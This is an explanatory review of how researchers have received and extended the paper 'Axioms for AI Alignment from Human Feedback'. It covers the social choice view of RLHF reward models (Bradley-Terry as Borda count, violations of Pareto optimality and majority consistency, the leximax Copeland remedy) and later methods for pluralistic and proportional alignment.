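# How researchers have received "Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" by Luise Ge and colleagues

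## The paper and the movement to apply voting theory to AI training

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and five colleagues from Washington University in St. Louis and Harvard asked whether the standard way of training AI models on human preferences makes sense when people disagree. They tested it against axioms from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In that field, an axiom is a property that a method of combining preferences must have in every case. They proved that the standard method can break two seemingly mild axioms, one of which requires only that the method respect a preference everybody shares.

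### How RLHF turns comparisons into a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has already learned to write from a large amount of text. The model produces answers to a prompt, and annotators, often paid contractors, compare two answers at a time and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a single number meant to reflect human preference. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

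Fitting the reward model takes an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that an annotator prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Equal rewards give even odds, a one-point lead gives about a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. For every comparison that $a$ won against $b$, the Bradley-Terry loss adds a penalty of $\ln(1+e^{r(b)-r(a)})$, which is close to zero if $a$ has a much higher reward and grows steadily as $b$'s reward rises above $a$'s. The developer looks for the rewards with the smallest total penalty.

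Suppose that 60 out of 100 comparisons favour $a$. Perhaps all the annotators think $a$ is slightly better and sometimes choose $b$ by mistake. Or perhaps 60 of them firmly want $a$ and 40 firmly want $b$. The data and the fitted reward gap, about 0.41, are the same in both cases. But in the second case the developer has held an election with the loss function as the voting rule, probably without thinking of it that way.

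### The hidden voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule this is. They studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. Their opening example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly disadvantages the poorer students.

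Their theorem is that a Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the other options. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer must equal the average win rate in the data, which is the Borda score. Predicted win rates rise with reward, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments, so Siththaranjan and colleagues rediscovered it in a new setting. The theorem holds under idealised conditions: unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and, importantly, complete freedom to give each answer any reward.

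Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda score of a colour is the number of head-to-head votes it collects:

| Colour | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Borda score |
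|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people put blue first. Without green on the list, blue would beat red by three votes to two, so the outcome depends on an option that is nobody's favourite. People can also game the rule, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warned about annotators in general. If the three blue supporters pretended to like red least, red's score would drop to 4 and blue would win.

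The example differs from a real chatbot. To get a model that answers "red", Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume that training pushes almost all the probability onto the top-scoring word, which happens only when the penalty for leaving the original model is negligible. Red is also not obviously the wrong answer. Two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, and Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broad acceptability over a narrower majority. They also point out that many developers keep only the majority verdict on each comparison and discard the size of the majority before fitting a model. Under ideal conditions, this is equivalent to using Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Blue wins two contests and red wins one, so a developer who prepared the data this way would get blue.

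### Early calls for social choice

An early paper on the subject, Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (October 2023), applied two famous impossibility theorems to RLHF. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no rule that produces a consistent ranking of three or more options can also respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options without regard to a third, and avoid giving one person all the power. Amartya Sen's theorem shows that no rule can both respect unanimity and guarantee at least two people the final say over a private matter that concerns only them. Mishra concluded that developers should disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users instead of one model aligned with everybody. The argument is limited as a criticism of RLHF because Arrow's theorem applies to every voting rule, so it gives developers no reason to swap one for another.

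Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) made the broader case in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Its twelve authors, mostly computer scientists and philosophers, drew on a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They argued that RLHF already combines people's judgments, but in an opaque and possibly flawed way, and that developers would do better to choose openly how to combine them.

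One of those choices is who gives the feedback. Developers have tended to recruit people through crowdwork and contracting platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from research on selecting citizens' assemblies, or letting the people a system affects vote for representatives. Another choice is the form of the feedback. Annotators could rank answers, rate them, approve or reject them, or write comments for a language model to convert into formal preferences. The feedback should be natural for people to give, informative about what they value, and usable in training, but many formats meet only two of these criteria.

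The main proposal for combining people's judgments is to add an explicit vote. A jury ranks the answers to each prompt, a voting rule merges the rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In a variant, the developer trains a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then merges the predicted ratings of a representative sample.

The choice of voting rule can determine which option wins. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which 4 voters rank them ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. Borda puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which resolves a cycle of majorities by ignoring the narrowest one, puts B first.

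They did not say which rule AI developers should use, but they warned that Borda works badly with clones, which are options so similar that voters treat them almost alike. This is a problem for chatbots, which can easily produce two nearly identical answers. They also left open which of the traditional requirements belong in AI training. Even anonymity, which requires that it make no difference who cast which ballot, might be wrong if some annotators know more than others.

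### A technical forerunner

The mathematical groundwork dates from 2020, when Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia put Bradley-Terry and similar models through the same kind of test in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. They had in mind systems such as one for kidney exchange, whose designers asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two patients should receive a kidney and fitted a single model to everyone's answers. A model of one person's noisy judgment does not obviously describe a crowd, and Noothigattu and colleagues called the pooling a "leap of faith".

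They found that Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality, which requires a method to rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. But it fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires a method to output the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of options, if such a ranking exists.

The proof of the positive result works by swapping two rewards. Suppose $a$ does better than $b$ against every other option and beats $b$ more often than it loses to $b$, but $b$ has the higher reward. Swapping their rewards would improve the fit, so the original rewards cannot have been the best. This works only if the developer can set each reward separately. In a practical reward model, one set of parameters produces all the scores, so changing one score tends to change the others. Ge and colleagues, again including Procaccia, showed that Pareto optimality can fail when the reward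 must be a weighted sum of an answer's features.

Researchers already knew before 2024 that Bradley-Terry can override a majority, which also follows from the Borda result, as the example with the colours shows. The new and surprising finding in 2024 was that it can override a preference that everybody shares.

### The argument in four premises

Ge and colleagues worked on the paper from September 2023 to May 2024. They say a wave of independent papers linking voting and RLHF appeared during that time, and they cite nine. One of the nine, the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, also cites Ge and colleagues' work, so neither paper is really a response to the other. Ge and colleagues thought the position papers lacked technical results. They presented their own paper as a spotlight in the 2024 main track of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference.

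Their case comes down to four premises:

1. Annotators disagree because they hold different values, and not only because they make mistakes.
2. Fitting one reward to such people is a way of combining preferences, which makes it a problem of social choice.
3. The way to judge a method of combining preferences is to ask which axioms it satisfies.
4. RLHF as developers practise it fails basic axioms that other methods satisfy.

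The argument depends on the first premise more than it seems to. If all annotators were trying to perceive the same underlying quality, fitting a Bradley-Terry model would be a reasonable way to estimate it, and an occasional clash with the majority would not be a serious problem. Ge and colleagues answer that people can have "legitimate differences of opinion rooted in different values or priorities". That is surely true of some prompts, but they argue it from the nature of the questions rather than from annotation data, so it remains open how much actual disagreement is of this kind.

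Other researchers share the second premise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 paper on learned voting mechanisms, holds that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

A sympathetic reader might accept that RLHF is a kind of voting but still want to judge it by its average benefit rather than by axioms. Ge and colleagues write only that the axiomatic approach "may be more suitable" when preferences truly differ.

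Ge and colleagues are bolder on the fourth point. Their theorem covers rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, and from it they infer that "the prevailing practice of RLHF is flawed from an axiomatic viewpoint". The inference relies on the fact that a reward model often consists of a large network that turns an answer into a list of numbers, and a last layer that takes their weighted sum. If the network is held fixed, the reward is linear in those numbers. Micha (2025), in a one-page summary also titled *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, drew the practical conclusion that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when preferences are diverse.

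### How later authors cite it

Theorists cite the paper as the origin of linear social choice, a model in which each answer is a list of numerical features and every preference, including the collective one, is a weighted sum of them. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, credit it with introducing the model and build on its definitions. They work independently of the original team, at two Indian institutes, and share no author with the paper. Other work on the model has closer ties to the original team. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) both adopt the framework with extra assumptions, and the 2026 paper credits existing bounds on lost benefit in the model to a 2025 paper with Ge as first author.

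People who want to replace RLHF usually cite the paper to show what is wrong with RLHF. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, whose affiliations include Google DeepMind, cite it in the first sentence of their abstract as showing that RLHF can fail to respect the majority. The credit is fair but slightly misplaced, since their own colour example reaches the same conclusion from the Borda result. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which is about giving groups influence in proportion to their size, cites the paper more as a reference, for a fuller discussion of Pareto efficiency and a related axiom.

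It has also become teaching material. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) restates and proves the theorem, describes the voting rule that Ge and colleagues proposed as a fix, and runs both methods in a simulation. Rawat was not involved in the original paper and writes for social scientists, many of whom will know Arrow's theorem better than RLHF. The Borda result is also taught on its own. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, teaches students to connect it to Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

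The fullest treatment is the June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues in the journal *ACM SIGecom Exchanges*. It starts with the Borda result, then covers clones and the failure of unanimity, and finally considers how much benefit a developer loses by learning from comparisons alone and whether a method without a single reward would do better. The survey gives the unanimity failure its own section, but this is weak evidence of outside acceptance because four of its six authors (Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira) also co-wrote the paper that established the failure. They are more guarded than they were in 2024, though, noting that in many settings developers train the whole network along with the last layer, and now describing the linear model as "an analytically convenient special case".

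## Whether a reward model respects unanimous and majority preferences

The finding that Bradley-Terry can override a unanimous preference is a theorem about linear social choice, so its scope depends on what that model assumes and what the two axioms require.

### The two axioms in the linear model

Ge and colleagues model the reward for an answer $c$ as a weighted sum of its features, $r_\theta(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle$, where $x_c$ is the list of features and $\theta$ is the list of weights. Each annotator has private weights and ranks all the answers by the resulting rewards. An aggregation rule combines everyone's rankings into one collective ranking, which must also come from some list of weights.

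Unlike an ordinary election, a linear reward model may be unable to produce some rankings. Suppose three answers have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. As Nasipuri and colleagues point out, a positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight in the reverse order, so only two of the six rankings are possible.

Let $w_{a \succ b}$ be the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. The axioms are then:

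- Pareto optimality: if $w_{a \succ b} = 1$, the rule must rank $a$ above $b$.
- Pairwise majority consistency: suppose there is a ranking that puts $a$ above $b$ exactly when $w_{a \succ b} > 1/2$, for every pair. If that ranking is attainable, the rule must return it.

Pairwise majority consistency does not apply when the majorities form a Condorcet cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) or when no weights produce the majority ranking. Pareto optimality has neither exception, and every standard voting rule satisfies it in ordinary elections.

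### The theorem

A loss-based rule picks the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{a \neq b} n_{a \succ b}\; \ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big),$$

where $n_{a \succ b}$ is the number of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for each of them when $b$'s reward exceeds $a$'s by a given amount. Bradley-Terry is the case $\ell(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$. Theorem 3.1 of the paper covers every penalty that is strictly convex, and every convex penalty that never decreases, provided that some reward gap costs less than a gap of zero. (Without that proviso, a developer could minimise the loss by giving every answer the same reward.) All such rules fail both axioms, which means that for each rule there is some set of answers and annotators on which it breaks them. Hinge loss and exponential loss, two common alternatives to Bradley-Terry, are also on the list.

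The theorem holds even when the developer has every annotator's complete ranking, which is far more than any real data set contains. Collecting more comparisons of the same answers would therefore not remove the problem.

### A worked example

The proof uses six answers with two features each. Three of them, $a$, $b$ and $c$, are far apart. The other three, $a'$, $b'$ and $c'$, are copies shifted by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Two thirds of the annotators rank the answers $a, a', b, b', c', c$, and one third rank them $c', c, b', b, a', a$. Everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$, but the two groups disagree about every other pair.

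| Answer | Features | Majority's reward, weights (1, 4) | Minority's reward, weights (−1, 0) | Bradley-Terry reward, weights (0.47, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $(2, 1)$ | $6$ | $-2$ | $0.94$ |
| $a'$ | $(2-\varepsilon, 1)$ | $6-\varepsilon$ | $-2+\varepsilon$ | $0.94-0.47\varepsilon$ |
| $b$ | $(1, 1)$ | $5$ | $-1$ | $0.47$ |
| $b'$ | $(1-\varepsilon, 1)$ | $5-\varepsilon$ | $-1+\varepsilon$ | $0.47-0.47\varepsilon$ |
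| $c'$ | $(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon/2)$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $-0.47\varepsilon$ |
| $c$ | $(0, 0)$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

To find the Bradley-Terry weights, let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero, so that each copy merges with its original and only three answers matter. The reward of $c$ is always 0, and the best fit puts $b$ halfway between $c$ and $a$. Call the step between neighbours $t$. The predicted win rates of $a$ against $b$ and against $c$ must average two thirds, which is the same condition that produces the Borda result:

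$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-2t}} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

The solution is $t \approx 0.47$. The first weight equals the gap between $a$ and $b$, so it is 0.47. The two weights sum to the reward of $b$, which is also 0.47, so the second weight is 0. For small positive $\varepsilon$, the best weights barely change. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ they are about (0.46, 0.01), and $c'$ still scores below $c$, which violates Pareto optimality. The result also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the majority's ranking is attainable and the rule returns a different one.

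In the published proof, Ge and colleagues mistakenly give the majority the weights (1, 1), under which $c'$ scores $-\varepsilon/2$ and ranks below $c$. Nasipuri and colleagues note in an October 2026 footnote that the proof has an incorrect parameter value, which can be corrected. Weights of (1, 4) work with the numbers used here. More generally, if $c'$ is at $(-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon)$, the majority can have weights $(1, k)$ for any $k$ above $1/\delta$. The theorem still holds because the rest of the proof uses only the rankings.

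### Why the loss gives up the unanimous pair

Ranking $c'$ above $c$ would require a second weight more than twice the first. The best weights near that limit are about (0.22, 0.43), which shrink the gap between $a$ and $b$ from 0.47 to 0.22 and worsen the fit on the twelve comparisons between the $a$, $b$ and $c$ groups. That loss of fit stays roughly the same however close the copies are, but the gain from ranking $c'$ above $c$ shrinks with $\varepsilon$. When the copies are close enough, ranking $c'$ above $c$ therefore makes the overall fit worse.

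Disagreement among annotators keeps the weights small. If all the annotators had the same ranking, the developer could multiply their weights by a huge number and fit every comparison almost perfectly. But when annotators disagree on a comparison, a huge gap between the two options' rewards adds a huge penalty for each annotator who preferred the lower-scoring option. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget that goes mostly to comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features.

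They show that with an explicit budget, the failure needs only one annotator. For example, a person with weights (0.5, 1) ranks the answers $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 0)$ and $c = (-0.01, 0.01)$ in the order $a$, $c$, $b$. If the fitted weights must have length 1, almost all of the achievable improvement comes from raising $a$ above the other two, so the best weights are close to (1, 0), and $c$ falls below $b$. No annotators disagree here, so the failure comes from fitting many comparisons with too few parameters rather than from voting.

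The reversal in the six-answer example is also tiny. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $c'$ trails $c$ by about 0.005, which would hardly change how often a trained model gave either answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that aggressive training can magnify small errors in the reward, but training would have to be very aggressive for this one to matter. The theorem shows that a reversal can happen, but not how large or common reversals are in practice.

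### Counting only majorities does not help

One fix is to penalise the reward model only when it ranks a pair of answers differently from the majority, regardless of the majority's size. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores pairwise majority consistency for essentially any non-decreasing penalty. But neither this fix nor any other rule based only on which answer wins each pair restores Pareto optimality.

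Their proof uses nine answers with four features. Eight of them have one feature equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0. The ninth, $c^*$, has all four features equal to 1/5. A majority prefers $c^*$ to each of the others, but no weights can rank it first. Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always less than the largest absolute value among the weights, and one of the other eight answers has a reward equal to that value.

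Whichever answer that is, Ge and colleagues construct five annotators who produce exactly the same majorities and who all prefer $c^*$ to it. A rule that uses only majorities returns the same ranking for these annotators as for others who are split, so it overrides a unanimous preference. This matters in practice because, as the previous section described, many developers already reduce their data to majority verdicts before fitting. That would be safe for unanimity in an ordinary election, but it is not in the linear model.

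### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

The paper's remedy adds the missing information. It starts from each answer's Copeland score, its number of head-to-head wins, and fills the collective ranking from the top:

1. List every pair on which all annotators agree, and allow only attainable rankings that respect all of these pairs.
2. Put in first place the answer with the highest Copeland score that can come first in some allowed ranking.
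3. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place the same way, then third, and so on to the bottom.

At least one allowed ranking always exists, because any annotator's own ranking respects every unanimous pair and is attainable by assumption. In the six-answer example, the Copeland scores run from 5 for $a$ down to 0 for $c$, which gives the majority's ranking. The weights (1, 4) produce that ranking, so the rule returns it, with $c'$ above $c$.

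Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies both axioms and two more. If a majority ranks an answer first, the rule does too, and a winning answer never loses first place because an annotator moves it up. The computation is manageable because, for $m$ answers, it takes on the order of $m^2$ small linear programs, each of which checks whether suitable weights exist. Instead of full rankings, the developer needs only the majority verdicts and the unanimous pairs, which sampling can approximate.

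The proposed rule fails separability, however, which requires that if two groups of annotators each produce the same ranking, the combined group must produce it too. Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with individual annotators, satisfies separability when restricted to attainable rankings, but then it fails Pareto optimality, the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. Forcing it to meet that requirement makes it lose separability. The proposed rule also determines only the order of the answers. Many lists of weights produce the same order with different gaps between the answers' scores, and those gaps affect the later training of the language model. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and say they did not aim to outperform existing methods.

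### Richer reward models and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy, neither of whom co-wrote the original paper, kept loss-based training and asked whether a more flexible reward model or better-chosen comparisons would fix the problem. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, because some developers have a model judge answers against a written list of principles. If the reward model fails Pareto optimality in this setting, an answer can be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward.

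Ge and colleagues prove in their first theorem that Bradley-Terry can fail both axioms even when the reward is a polynomial of the features, whatever limit the developer sets on its degree. In the proof, two thirds of the votes depend on feature $x$ alone and one third on feature $y$ alone. Across almost all the answers, $y$ falls by 2 whenever $x$ rises by 1. The majority prefers answers with high $x$, which in this pattern have a low $x+y$, and the best-fitting reward is $-x-y$. If an answer is then added that is slightly better than an existing one on both features, everybody prefers it, but the reward model scores it lower.

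Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer. For every width of two or more, Pareto optimality can fail under some finite cap on the parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind language models.

These theorems have limited implications because the developer fixes the model's size before the problematic answers are chosen. The polynomial construction needs four answers at degree 1, eight at degree 2, and more at higher degrees. For any given set of answers, a flexible enough model can assign any reward to each one, and Bradley-Terry then respects unanimity, as it does in the older results on unrestricted rewards. Neither case describes real reward models well, since they have billions of parameters but also score answers they have never seen.

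Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality, even on pairs outside the training data, if the training comparisons are evenly distributed and at least two voters have weights pointing in different directions. Each comparison is represented by the difference between two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. The comparisons must cover all directions evenly and have the same length. The loss for each voter then depends only on the length of the fitted weights and their angle to the voter's own weights. If the fitted weights went against a unanimous preference, rotating them could bring them closer to every voter's weights at once and lower the loss, so they could not have been the best weights.

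Both conditions matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can still fail when the directions are even but the lengths are unequal, using a counterexample whose proof they completed with GPT-6. A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is much harder when answers have hundreds of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons it would take.

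Pairwise majority consistency fails even with this ideal data, but they doubt that it is desirable in this case. If 51% of votes follow one set of weights and 49% follow another, the axiom requires the result to follow the 51% completely, and a shift of two points would reverse it. A developer might well prefer a compromise.

### Measuring violations on real rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that annotators' preferences are linear. Without it, there may be no weights that respect every unanimous pair, so leximax Copeland can fail. They add a separate correction to each answer's reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. Where majority preferences form cycles, they discard enough of them to break the cycles but keep every unanimous preference.

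A correction for each answer is useless for answers that the model has not yet written. Their final method therefore also charges the linear part of the reward for each comparison it gets wrong, and the developer deploys only the linear part. They tested it on the Machine Deliberation data, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written about a political question. With 500 questions, 2,000 statements and 768 features, they counted how often the fitted reward reversed a unanimous or majority preference:

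| Method | All violations | Violations of unanimous preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 1.39% | 0.44% |

They report the improvement as a 16.12% reduction, but that figure is in percentage points. In relative terms, the method removes about 92% of the violations. The Bradley-Terry row suggests that a linear reward model can reverse about one in 45 unanimous preferences on real human rankings, at least when unanimity means agreement among five people.

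The comparison is less favourable to the new method than it looks. Nasipuri and colleagues describe no test on held-out comparisons, so the low rates may partly reflect a close fit to the training data. They also limited every weight to between −1 and 1 and stopped the Bradley-Terry fit after at most 100 iterations. The same weight limit applies to their method, but that method only has to separate answers by 0.00001, while Bradley-Terry fitting pushes towards much larger gaps. Such a limit causes the violations in Hollender and Kraiczy's single-annotator example, so the setup may have put Bradley-Terry at a disadvantage.

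The advantage on unanimous preferences also depends on the number of features. With the 768 features compressed to 500 and the same number of questions, Bradley-Terry reversed 3.34% of unanimous preferences and the new method reversed 5.07%. Bradley-Terry also did better on unanimity at 150, 200 and 250 features, although the new method always had fewer violations overall.

### Richer features expose more cycles

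More features mean fewer reversals in these tests, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that adding as many as possible has a drawback. They split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same because their features match. Agreement cost comes from preferences that no single reward can reproduce, such as Condorcet cycles.

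Their example has three answers with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where each beats the next by two to one in a cycle. If the model uses only the first feature, it must give the first and third answers equal rewards and predict a tie between them. If it uses both features, it can give all three answers different rewards, but no rewards can fit the cycle exactly. Each two-to-one win requires a reward gap of $\ln 2$, so the gaps around the cycle would have to add up to $3 \ln 2$, but the gaps around any cycle must add up to zero.

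Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and three public data sets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot conversations). As they added features, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. In their review of earlier work, they credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighting that enforces both axioms, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency fails even with ideal data.

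The growth in visible cycles limits the usefulness of majority consistency, because the axiom requires nothing once a cycle appears. The case for using fewer features is weaker. If the larger set of features includes the smaller one, the extra features cannot raise the lowest total loss a reward model can reach, because the model can give them no weight. Where the measured total did rise in such a case, the cause must be something else, such as incomplete fitting or sampling error.

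## How to represent people who disagree

A method can satisfy both axioms and still ignore a large minority. Suppose 60% of annotators share one list of weights and the other 40% have the opposite weights, so the two groups disagree about every pair of answers. No preference is unanimous, and pairwise majority consistency requires the method to follow the 60%'s ranking on every prompt. If the language model always gives the top-ranked answer, the 40% get their least favourite answer every time.

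### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems reflect a range of human views instead of one averaged view. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms. Each departs in its own way from the single collective ranking that Ge and colleagues look for:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents a range of reasonable answers. The developer has to decide which answers belong in the range, but not which one wins.
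- A steerable model adopts a view that the user or developer chooses, so there is a separate ranking for each view.
- A distributional model gives different answers as often as people in the population would. This requires frequencies, which a ranking does not contain.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) suggest giving a range of answers for advice and policy debates, steering for personal assistants, and the distributional form for creative work such as stories and images. They add that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues.

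### Pairwise calibration

Their method could support all three forms. The four authors, who all worked on the original axioms paper, replace the single reward model with a small set of reward models, each with a weight. If 70% of annotators prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, then models holding about 70% of the total weight should score $a$ higher. The calibration error of a set is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(a,b) - p(a,b))^2\big],$$

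where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$, $\hat p$ is the total weight of the reward models that score $a$ higher, and the average runs over prompts and pairs of answers.

A set of models can match preferences that no single reward can. For example, three equally weighted models that rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB exactly reproduce a Condorcet cycle with two-to-one majorities.

The main theorem is that for any error $\varepsilon$, $\lceil 1/(4\varepsilon) \rceil$ models are enough to achieve it, however many annotators there are. The proof is to pick $k$ annotators at random, as in an opinion poll, and give each a reward model that copies their preferences. The squared difference between the share of the sample that prefers $a$ and the true share is at most $1/(4k)$ on average, so at least one sample must do that well. Keeping the typical gap to 10 percentage points ($\varepsilon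 = 0.01$) takes at most 25 models, and keeping it to 5 points takes at most 100.

Developers cannot use the proof to build the set, because nobody knows the annotators' complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also show that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it, even for a single prompt with known shares. They therefore build the set one model at a time. The first reward model learns from the share of annotators who preferred each answer, and each later one learns from the remaining error.

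They trained eight models this way, starting from Llama-3-8B, on each of four data sets in which several annotators judged each pair. The data sets ranged from 3,217 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts to 263,256 pairs in PersonalLLM, whose ten annotators are reward models. On new prompts, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single model that votes all or nothing could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six models. On a pair that splits 70 to 30, such a single model has an error of at least 0.09. This is easy to beat, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70% win rate. A set is more useful later, when a developer trains one language model on each reward and some of those language models still give the minority's answer.

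The sets may capture differences in style more than differences in values. In one example, the first five reward models each picked the best of 100 answers to whether the Bible is based on facts. All five picked cautious, neutral answers that differed mainly in tone and emphasis, although the 100 answers may have included few of any other kind.

A set could also include a model that rewards extreme answers. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove models that disagree with annotators far more often than the best possible model does, with a limited loss of calibration. But the theorem covers only models that disagree more than twice as often as the best one. In MultiPref, the most divided of the four data sets, an average of 63% of annotators side with the majority, so even the best model disagrees with about 37% of judgments. The theorem would then cover only models that disagree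 with more than 74%, which offers little protection where people are this divided.

### Influence in proportion to numbers

Matching the vote on every pair of answers does not guarantee matching people's first choices. Kim, Zhang and two colleagues, none of whom worked on the axioms paper, give an example in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. In one population, a third of people rank three answers ABC, a third BAC and a third CAB. In another, two thirds rank them ABC and a third CBA. In both populations, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. But B is the first choice of a third of people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

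Kim and colleagues want the model to give each answer with a probability roughly proportional to the share of people who like it best. Since comparisons do not reveal that share, they use an upper bound. Everyone whose favourite is A votes for A in every comparison, so A's share of first choices cannot exceed its worst head-to-head result, $u_A$. Their method gives answer $i$ the probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

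In both example populations, the bounds are 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each answer's probability is then at least three quarters of its share of first choices, whichever population is real.

They prove that the method satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: moving an answer up in somebody's ranking never lowers its probability.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets at least as much probability.
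- Population-proportional alignment: every answer gets at least some positive fraction of its share of first choices.
- Population-bounded manipulability: there is a limit to how much probability a group can win for its favourite by misreporting its preferences. Under this method, a group with a share $w$ of the population cannot push its favourite above $(w+1)/2$, which is 70% for a group of 40%.

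Standard RLHF, treated as Borda count, satisfies the first two axioms but not the two new ones. However, the fraction that the third axiom guarantees can be small. If every comparison splits evenly, one answer could still be the favourite of half the population and the least favourite of the other half. No method based on pairwise data can therefore always guarantee more than $2/M$ of each share when there are $M$ answers, or a tenth when there are 20.

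In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF gave some films nothing. But people preferred the method's choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choice. The contrast with ordinary training was weaker in a test with a language model, which used 52,000 prompts and GPT-4.1 as the judge. For answers aimed at different levels of expertise, the worst-served group got 14% of its share under the new method and 13% under Direct Preference Optimization. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise in GPT-4.1's judgments, but the result also suggests that ordinary training does not always exclude minorities.

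### Proportionality against majority rule

A developer who wants more majority rule can make the probabilities proportional to $u_i e^{\beta u_i}$ and raise the parameter $\beta$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original method. As $\beta$ grows without limit, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest $u_i$. If some answer beats every other answer by a majority, it has the highest $u_i$.

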